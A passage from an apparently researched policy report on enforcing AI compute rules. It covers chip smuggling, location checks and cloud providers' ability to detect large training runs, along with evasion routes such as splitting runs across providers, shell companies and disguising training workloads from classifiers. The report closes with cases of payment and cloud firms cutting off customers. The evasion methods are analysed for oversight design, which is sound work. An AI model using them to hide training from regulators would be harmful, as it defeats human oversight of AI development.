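The price gap does not measure how many chips get through. Suppose 1,000 smuggled servers a month were reaching China at $1 million each. The price could rise to $2.8 million because a crackdown had halved the supply to 500, or because demand had grown so fast that buyers would pay that much even if 1,500 were arriving. Both pressures existed in 2026, when Chinese AI companies reported rapidly growing use of their models. The later figures are also asking prices, and some sellers show their stock only after payment. Few sales may happen at the highest quotes, since one trader said demand becomes very low above a certain price, according to The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of the Post's report.

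Scarcity also makes each successful shipment more profitable. Civil fines for breaking export controls can reach twice the value of the violation, according to Mondaq. In July 2025 a trader who bought a server for $300,000 and sold it for $450,000 made $150,000 before other costs and risked a fine of $900,000, if the sale price counts as the value. The expected fine would outweigh that profit only if the chance of paying it exceeded 17%. At October's prices, the profit would be $2.2 million and the fine $5.6 million, which raises the threshold to 39%. Prison sentences of up to 20 years probably deter people more. Still, a crackdown that raises prices has to catch a larger share of smugglers to deter the rest.

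### Location checks, inspections and staff

The main technical proposal is to make chips report where they are. In one version, a chip answers a signal from a trusted computer at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a computer in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. It cannot be in Shanghai, which is almost four times as far away. The check doesn't identify who is using the chip, so it would help against smuggling but not renting.

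The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some such safeguard. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and allowed periodic inspections of the buyer's site instead of electronic tracking. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that owners can prepare for inspections on a predictable schedule, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The order of 2,400 H100s, which went to China despite Nvidia's inspection requirement, supports this objection.

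The industry has disagreed about whether chip tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

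Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November, it told smaller foreign cloud companies to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips. It also promised physical inspections after delivery but named no penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips. By Epoch AI's figures, 100,000 B300s would make up less than 2% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Customers who install the software willingly are also the least likely to be smuggling.

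In early December, Congress was close to making chip tracking compulsory. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Neither chamber had voted on the final package. Nvidia has also cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half this year, according to TechRadar. Fewer buyers are easier to watch, but some of the companies that lost authorisation may have done nothing wrong.

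These measures give a small enforcement staff more information to act on. In 2025 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and its enforcement budget the year before was $55 million. Grunewald and Fist estimated that just three smuggling cases made more than that in profit. The White House asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. By November 2026 the government had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. That is a substantial effort for a small agency, but the cases cover far less trade than even the lower estimates of smuggling imply.

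### What carries over to a safety rule

Chinese buyers had advantages that most developers evading a safety rule would lack. Reselling the chips is legal in China, so traders could advertise online and supply many customers. BIS reportedly cannot investigate freely there, because of Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments. A developer evading a safety rule in France, for example, would be a single customer, and both the local police and foreign suppliers might be looking for it. It could not openly ask for 20,000 chips, and officials with a warrant could enter the building where it kept its chips.

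A frontier AI developer that lost its certificate would need many chips in one place, unless it could split its training run between smaller sites. Smugglers can supply a country through thousands of small sales, but such sales are useless to a developer of frontier models. The largest single broker's order in Epoch AI's list of cases was for 4,800 chips, less than a quarter of the number in the running example. The alleged Supermicro scheme was much larger, but it relied on an intermediary that could place huge orders for months without raising enough suspicion to be stopped. A known AI developer would struggle to find such an intermediary after losing its certificate.

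Hidden ownership would be harder to prevent. Someone can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators may need years to expose it. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and more than two years later nobody had announced charges. A large training run can finish in three months, so providers would have to identify the real customer before switching on the chips. A prosecution would come too late to stop the run.

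Of the ways buyers have evaded chip controls, renting abroad would be the easiest for AI developers to copy. A French developer could rent chips from a provider in a country without the safety rule, with no need to smuggle hardware or forge documents. The United States took more than three years after first banning the chips to restrict such rentals clearly, even though it had strong strategic reasons to do so and controlled the supply of new hardware. To close this route for a safety rule, the countries that host large data centres would have to agree on the same duty, or the United States would have to threaten their chip supplies again. If one of those governments protected the developer instead, the developer would be as safe as the buyers in Shenzhen.

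## Technical tests: what a cloud provider can see, and training split across providers

A cloud company can enforce a rule about large training runs only if it can tell which customers are doing them. It already meters each customer's computing use for billing. But it knows very little about what a customer's model learns or how safely it behaves, and customers expect the company to respect their privacy.

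### What the provider's records contain

Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers and found that they often collect more technical data than they need for billing, because it helps them run their machines efficiently. The table summarises the data providers had in 2024.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
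| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Customer's name, address and payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | Does not apply |

Chip counts and hours are the most reliable records because the provider owns the chips and switches them on. The provider also meters the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which can help it judge whether machines elsewhere are working on the same job.

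A safety assessor would mostly want the information in the last row. A provider cannot tell from its own records whether a customer trained a model on novels or on computer viruses, whether the finished model helps people build weapons, or whether anybody tested it. Providers open customers' files only with permission, to keep a cluster working, or when the law compels them.

### Estimating the size of a run

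Written as a formula, the estimate that a provider can make from its billing records is:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data. A customer might rent 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and run them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. The total would be 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but less than a third of California's 10²⁶.

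The table shows the same calculation for the 20,000 chips in the running example and for 760 chips, which is just enough to exceed the export rule's limit of 12 million TPP.

| H100s | Total after 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | About a year | About 10 years |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 29 days | 289 days |
| 20,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 14 days | 145 days |

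These times are shorter than those based on Heim and colleagues' example of 60,000 H100s, which implies a peak speed of only about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, instead of 10²⁶. The higher peak speed and higher utilisation together cut the time that 20,000 chips need to reach 10²⁶ operations from 270 days to 145.

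Even the peak speed is partly a guess, because the bill doesn't show whether the customer used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, according to the hardware figures in Rahman's study of distributed training. Counters on the chips record how many instructions the chips carry out, though the provider may need the chip maker's software to read the counters. Power readings are less precise, because power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

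A twofold error matters only for customers near a threshold. The provider can ignore a customer with 50 chips and ask one with 10,000 what it is doing. If that customer says it trained ten small models instead of one large one, the customer can submit its records, and the provider can compare them with the chips and hours it billed.

### Telling training from other work

A customer's total includes everything it did with the chips, so to work out how much was training, a provider can look for training's physical effects. When a finished model answers a query, data passes through it in one direction. Training adds a second pass, which calculates how to correct the model and takes about twice as much computation as the first. In a large training run, thousands of chips also stay busy at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and communicate little with the outside world.

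In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well software could recognise these effects. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Some jobs trained models, some ran finished ones, and others did unrelated work such as video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They then trained a program on these readings, and it could tell training jobs from all the others with 98.2% accuracy, without access to the jobs' code or data.

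The researchers also tested the program against 20 families of disguise. It always recognised a disguise once it had been given examples of it. On families withheld one at a time, its accuracy averaged about 95%, excluding disguises built with knowledge of how the program worked. Against those, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. Training requires its second pass, so a customer can hide that pass only by spreading it out or doing less of it, and both take extra time or money. This favours the provider, especially when a run already costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

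False alarms are a bigger problem than the 98.2% suggests. Suppose a provider screens 1,000 large rentals that customers say are not for training, and 20 of those customers are lying. At the error rates in the test, the program would catch nearly all of the 20 but also flag about 30 honest customers, so the provider would have to investigate before refusing anyone. The program reports a probability, and its user can choose how high it must be to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to tolerate more false alarms than providers, who want to keep their customers.

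The largest machines in the test had eight chips, compared with tens of thousands in a frontier run. The researchers also ran all the jobs themselves, a reason Heim and colleagues had given for doubting similar results from earlier studies. Disguised training was easier to detect on eight chips than on one, because traffic between chips gives another clue. That is encouraging, but nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier-sized commercial cluster.

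The method also depends on the readings being genuine. A customer who rents computing time usually cannot alter them, because the provider controls the machine, but a developer that owns its chips could, unless the chips had tamper-resistant hardware. Classification therefore works better for a cloud company checking its customers than for a regulator checking a developer that owns its chips.

Measuring a chip's power draw from outside might avoid this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to a single H200 and recorded its power draw ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in their classifier's training data. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies the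 idea to a whole site, where the method must pick out one large training run among many smaller jobs. That study used simulated power readings, so its method still needs testing at a real data centre.

Newer training methods may blur the distinction between training a model and running it, which all these tests rely on. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the best ones. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which looks like ordinary use of a finished model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that in INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run by the company Prime Intellect, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the model. A provider that counted only the updates would have missed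 four-fifths of the run's computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart.

### Training across several sites

A developer may also spread one training run over several sites. This is difficult with ordinary training methods because all the chips exchange corrections to the model after every batch of data. Epoch AI calculates that training a model of DeepSeek V3's size this way over typical home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

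Newer methods need far less communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then compresses its changes and sends them. The sites combine these changes and all continue from the same updated model.

The largest published run of this kind by total computation trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run as open to anyone with suitable hardware. At least 70 participants took part overall, but each round had at most 20, typically with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, so about 160 chips were in use at a time. In each round, participants computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds. The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% in INTELLECT-1,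 an earlier run with a much smaller model.

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B by its developers' own measurements, so it is far behind current frontier models. Meta released Llama 2 70B in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a larger model (107 billion parameters) over a one-gigabit network. But the size of a run also depends on how much text the model is trained on, and Rahman still counts Covenant-72B as the largest run.

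No single chip owner could have stopped the Covenant run by withdrawing, because the system replaced participants who left. But all participants exchanged results through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company. Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing the accounts, at least until the organisers moved to another storage company. Even a run open to anyone may therefore depend on an intermediary, though storage is much easier to replace than 20,000 chips.

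The 94.5% figure does not include all the efficiency lost by splitting a run. While the sites work separately, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging the copies loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase reduces effective compute by the same factor, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one in a single cluster. Published experiments have used far fewer sites.

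Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest frontier models. The internet-based runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the frontier, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubted that the trends would continue, because the growing networks would need people to supply the chips. Based on the largest volunteer computing project and Bitcoin's network, it estimated that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and it did not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

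A training network as fast as Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was at its peak could cross the EU's safety threshold while remaining well behind the leading developers. At that speed, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Rahman's simulation, published in May 2026, suggests that distributed training could exceed every compute threshold now in law, though at a sharply rising cost for the largest models. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, so its figures for the largest runs are very uncertain.

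Frontier developers might instead split a run because no single site has enough electricity. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from Epoch AI, describes a hypothetical run using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first. A dozen enormous data centres would be hard to hide, but if they had different owners, each owner would see only part of the run.

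### Adding up across providers

Suppose the developer that wanted 10,000 H100s for 90 days instead rents 2,500 from each of four cloud companies. Ignoring the efficiency lost by splitting the run, each company provides about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, although the whole run is about three times the threshold. If each company has to check only the computing it sells, all four can follow the rule without asking for proof of compliance. Bank customers do much the same when they split a large deposit to avoid a report, which investigators call structuring.

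Splitting a run this way is inconvenient. *Thomson* (2026), an account of training a model on rented chips, says the developers used several cloud providers and moved quickly between regions as capacity became available. But they did not consider scattered capacity a substitute for a single well-connected cluster, which few locations could offer at an acceptable price. A developer would probably accept the extra cost and delay only if it had a strong reason to avoid the rule.

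Heim and colleagues argue that standardising and combining providers' reports would stop developers from evading rules in this way. The simplest method is for every provider to report its large customers to one agency, which adds up each customer's usage. The reporting threshold has to be lower than the safety threshold. If providers reported every customer that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to split the 3 × 10²⁵ run among at least 30 providers to avoid being reported. Few countries have that many companies able to rent out hundreds of suitable chips at once.

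A lower reporting threshold also covers more ordinary customers, because 320 or so H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Many of these customers would be businesses and universities with no frontier model, but a report need not interrupt their service. The agency would ask for proof of compliance only when a customer's combined total approached the safety threshold. The customer could then show that it had run several unrelated projects.

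A provider that looks only at a customer's total computation could miss a developer that starts training there, then moves the half-finished model to another provider. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers estimate how fast a customer is computing as well as how much it has computed. A customer renting 10,000 H100s for three weeks uses only 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but at that speed it would pass the EU's threshold in another eight days, whether it stayed with the same provider or switched.

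The agency would also need each customer's beneficial owner, in a common format, to recognise that four accounts held by subsidiaries with different names belonged to the same developer. It would still find it hard to tell unrelated projects from parts of one run unless each provider could classify its own workloads. Rahman and Tajdari point out that an earlier argument that regulators could detect structuring depends on providers being able to do this.

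Providers could exchange the information directly, but each would then learn how much computing its competitors had sold and to whom. A government agency could collect the figures and keep them confidential, but it would have no information about foreign providers' customers unless those providers' governments joined the scheme.

### Compute as a measure of danger

Even a perfect total of the computing used in training would be only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and it is becoming less reliable. Rahman uses an estimate that better algorithms make initial training three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and drop below the EU's threshold in a little over two years. Chips also provide about 37% more computing per dollar each year. Together, the two trends would reduce the cost of a $100 million training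 run to about $24 million after one year and $6 million after two.

A fixed threshold is therefore better at catching the first developer to reach a new ability than those that follow. Heim and colleagues defend the use of compute partly because new abilities, and their risks, are likely to appear first in models that need a great deal of it. That is a good reason to watch the largest runs. But if a model can help people make biological weapons, a similar model is still dangerous when a tenth developer trains it for a fraction of the original cost. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more lawful customers.

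Developers who follow others can further reduce the computing they need through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can acquire much of the large one's skill with far less computing, so the provider that hosts its training sees only a small run. A law could also count the computing that went into the large model, but the provider would then have to know where the training data came from. The company that runs the large model may be better placed to notice distillation, because collecting enough answers can require unusually heavy use of its service.

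Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Rahman notes that this can substitute for a larger training run. The extra computing would not count toward a threshold for training. Setting the threshold for all computing would include it, but could also cover a company that ran a popular chatbot and trained nothing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no comprehensive framework for regulating computing after training.

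Governments can set lower thresholds for training that seems especially risky. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a run above 10²³ FLOP if they trained the model mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The 760 H100s in the earlier calculation could perform that many operations in about four days. But a provider's meters do not show what kind of data a customer is using, so the provider would have to rely on the customer's declaration.

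### Proving what ran without revealing it

Hardware could let a customer prove some of these facts without handing over its code or data. Many recent processors, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that keeps data secret even from the machine's operator. It can also issue a signed statement about which program ran inside it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that Google, Microsoft's Azure and Tencent already rent out virtual machines with this protection. Using TEEs to check compliance with AI rules is still mostly at the proposal stage.

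*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated such an audit on a small scale, using a prototype that runs standard tests on a model inside a trusted execution environment. The auditor can test the model without seeing it or revealing the questions to the developer. Users can later check that the model they are using is the one that was tested. The researchers tried the prototype on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. A cloud company could not rely on this method until it worked for the largest commercial models without slowing them too much.

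Proving that a cluster ran a particular test is easier than proving that it did nothing else. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to prove the second. They would put a device on every wire that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. The device would calculate a hash of everything that passed through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change, but nobody can work out the data from it.

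An auditor could later pick some of the traffic and demand the original data. The operator would send the data to a secure facility, which would confirm that it matched the hash and check it for signs of an undeclared job without showing it to the auditor. An operator could still train a secret model inside the data centre, but would find it very hard to send the finished model out over the network without leaving evidence. Other measures would have to stop somebody from taking the model out on a disk.

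This system is a design, as is the broader one in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which Cankaya calls a working draft. Both are meant for agreements between governments that do not trust each other's equipment. A cloud company checking a tenant has an easier task because it already controls the building and the network. It might need only some of the protections, though its customers would want assurance that it could not read their traffic.

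None of these methods would let a cloud company judge safety on its own. A signed statement from a chip could prove that a model took a certain test and scored 92%, but somebody would still have to decide whether the test was hard enough and the score high enough. The company could measure how much computing a developer used, but it would need an auditor or regulator to establish whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

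## Cases in which intermediaries cut off AI developers and other firms

Measuring a customer's computing helps a regulator only if the provider will act on the result. Cloud and payment companies have refused customers many times, usually when no law required it. The table lists eight cases in which they did so or were pressured to. For comparison, it also includes an export-control order that the US government gave directly to a developer.

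| Target | Who wanted the cut-off | Did a law require it? | Service withheld | How long | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | US politicians criticised the site; suppliers cited their own rules | No | Hosting, donations by card and PayPal | Years, for some services | Moved and kept publishing |
| Backpage, 2015 | An Illinois sheriff | No | Visa and Mastercard payments | No known return | Found other ways to collect money |
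| Parler, 2021 | Amazon | No | Cloud hosting | Offline for about five weeks | Moved, and later tightened moderation |
| Civitai, 2025 | Its card processor | No | Card payments | From 22 May; Civitai promised them back in June | Removed all images of real people |
| Tensor.Art, 2025 | Payment processors | No | None known | Does not apply | Restricted sexual and celebrity content |
| Steam and itch.io, 2025 | A campaign group, then payment firms | No | None known; payments at risk | Does not apply | Removed or hid adult games |
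| Grok, 2026 | Critics of sexual deepfakes | No | None known | Does not apply | Restricted its image tools while governments investigated |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The President and the Defense Secretary | Disputed in court | Military work; officials threatened far more | Continuing | Kept its restrictions and sued |
| Anthropic, June 2026 (direct order) | The Commerce Department | Yes | Two models, for all users | 18 days | Complied |

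These cases cannot be used to estimate a success rate, because courts and journalists mostly deal with cut-offs that somebody contests. If payment firms had warned 200 websites in 2025 and 190 had quietly complied, the public record would still consist mainly of the other ten. The cases are also little help in predicting how a frontier developer would respond to losing an essential supplier. Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok, are the only frontier developers in the table, and neither is known to have lost its chips, rented computing or card payments.

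### Image generators and card payments

Users of Civitai, a website for sharing AI models and generating images, had made sexual images of real people without their consent, as 404 Media had repeatedly reported. In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would lose card payments on the 23rd, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users would then be unable to start memberships or buy the site currency they spent on generating images. The card processor stopped serving Civitai a day early and "without warning", according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). The site urged users to buy annual memberships while they could, and promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week.

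On 22 May Civitai also announced that it was removing every model and image that depicted a real person. Its *Policy Update* (2025) described this as a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. So the threat to its income had changed the site's conduct within days. The new rule went far beyond abuse and also banned harmless images, such as an ordinary picture of a politician. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed that week, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but it placed no duty on payment firms.

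In July a similar site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornography and depictions of celebrities because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Creators of models that generate such content were running out of easy places to host them. Both sites sold to individuals online, and a payment firm could check their compliance by looking at their pages.

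Grok is part of a much larger business, and no card network is publicly known to have refused to serve X or xAI during the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, even though subscribers were paying for the image tools. In August 2025, 47 state and territorial attorneys general urged payment companies to do more against tools for making sexual deepfakes. From late December, users of the social network X got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers, and within a week it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and British and Californian officials had opened investigations, so these changes are not good evidence of pressure from payment firms.

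The contrast between Civitai and X fits the earlier calculation, in which a provider drops a small customer but keeps a large one because dropping the large one would lose it more profit. But two cases cannot confirm that explanation. Sexual images were also a bigger part of Civitai's service than of X's, and payment firms may have complained to X in private.

The dispute over adult games in July 2025 shows how hard it can be to find out who decided to restrict a product. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games about rape and incest. Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, then banned content that broke the rules of its payment processors or the card networks, and itch.io hid all its adult games from search. Mastercard denied having required any restrictions on games. Valve replied that its processors had cited a Mastercard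 rule against transactions that damage the network's brand. A game maker whose work had disappeared could complain to the shop, but the shop was following its processor, which was acting on its own reading of a network's rule.

### WikiLeaks and Parler

WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables in November 2010. Amazon stopped hosting its site after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff contacted the company, but said it did so because WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations within about ten days of the first cables. No court had found the publication illegal, and the US Treasury later said it lacked the evidence to put WikiLeaks on a sanctions list. WikiLeaks claimed the payment blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue. It found other hosts and ways to accept donations, and kept publishing. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court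 upheld an order requiring a local card processor to reopen the account used for donations to WikiLeaks.

In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon closed the cloud account of Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. Amazon said that Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence, and gave it about a day's notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline until mid-February, when it returned with a smaller hosting company. Apple had also removed Parler from its app store, and Parler later tightened its moderation to get back in.

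Parler restored its service by changing hosts, but Apple controlled the only practical way to install Parler's app on an iPhone. Apple's demand therefore affected Parler's conduct more than Amazon's refusal did. A frontier developer would find it harder than Parler did to replace its computing provider, since far fewer companies can supply 20,000 AI chips than can host a social network.

### The threat to Anthropic's suppliers

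The most serious threat to a frontier developer's suppliers arose because Anthropic refused to drop two safety restrictions on its Claude models. Its usage policy barred the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Otherwise, he said, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

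Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have made Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that all three supplied the military and had invested in Anthropic. If they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic could have lost computing power and chips as well as money.

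The formal notice that Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their military contracts (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Google and Amazon also assured customers that Claude would remain available outside defence work (The Decoder, *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*). On 1 May the Pentagon signed AI contracts with seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (SiliconANGLE, *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic*, 2026). They had apparently not lost military business by continuing to deal with Anthropic.

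Lockheed Martin, by contrast, said it would follow the President's direction and look for other AI suppliers. It expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single one. Microsoft had more to lose, since it had invested in Anthropic and sold Claude to its own customers. When an official makes a vague threat, government suppliers with little at stake are likely to comply before reading the legal text.

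The threat still hurt Anthropic's sales, though the company did not give up either restriction. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the government's action, and one partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic itself forecast in a lawsuit that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect, but investors evidently expected it to prosper, because its valuation reportedly passed $900 billion later in the year.

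On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked the government's measures, and on 27 August it ruled most of them unlawful. The judge held that Hegseth had no authority to order what she called a "secondary boycott", in which the government punishes a company by forbidding others to deal with it. The law he had cited let him exclude a supplier from certain sensitive military systems, but not tell every defence contractor to stop doing business with that supplier. The department remained free to choose another AI company for its own work.

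The Pentagon said after the August ruling that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. It had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, and Anthropic was challenging that exclusion in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Defence contractors therefore still cannot use Claude in their work for the department, but the decision does not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

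Even this narrower ban may lead some contractors to go further than it requires and drop all of Anthropic's products, because they are unsure what it covers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers, for example, a personnel system that runs on Claude and indirectly supports a military contract.

### A direct order to the developer

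On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without involving the company's suppliers. All foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, were barred from using the models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that the reported method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

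Anthropic disagreed with the order but disabled both models that day. It cut off Americans too because, according to The Free Press Journal, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments.

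The government did not need a cloud company to enforce this order, which supports the argument that it can regulate a known, law-abiding developer directly. The case does not show what would have happened if Anthropic had defied the order, or whether the government could have stopped a training run as easily.

The order also made Anthropic a gatekeeper for its own users, and Anthropic refused access to all of them because it could not tell them apart. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

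### Persuasion and coercion

US officials may criticise a company and urge its suppliers to drop it, but the First Amendment stops them from threatening those suppliers in order to suppress speech. Private suppliers acting on their own may refuse a customer unless a contract or another law prevents it, so Parler could not use the First Amendment against Amazon.

Backpage v. Dart (2015) concerned a website for classified advertisements, including many for sex. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop allowing their cards to be used to buy its advertisements. He referred to money-laundering law and asked each company to name someone he could contact. Both stopped serving the site within days. A federal appeals court held that Dart had threatened the companies, not just expressed an opinion, even though he had no direct authority to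 regulate them. It barred him from making further threats and ordered him to send both companies a copy of the injunction.

Backpage won the case, but the ruling against the sheriff's threats did not oblige Visa or Mastercard to resume service, and neither is known to have done so. Federal authorities seized the site in 2018 and alleged that its operators had disguised payments after losing card processing. An official's unlawful pressure can therefore have a lasting effect even after a court condemns it.

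In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Department of Justice investigated banks and payment processors that served merchants it suspected of fraud, including some payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans. A banking regulator had earlier published a list of examples of high-risk merchants, which ranged from fraudulent schemes to lawful sellers of guns and tobacco. Critics said that banks were dropping lawful businesses to avoid trouble with the government. The regulator withdrew its list in 2014, and the department said in 2017 that the operation had ended. A lawsuit by payday lenders ended in a settlement in 2019.

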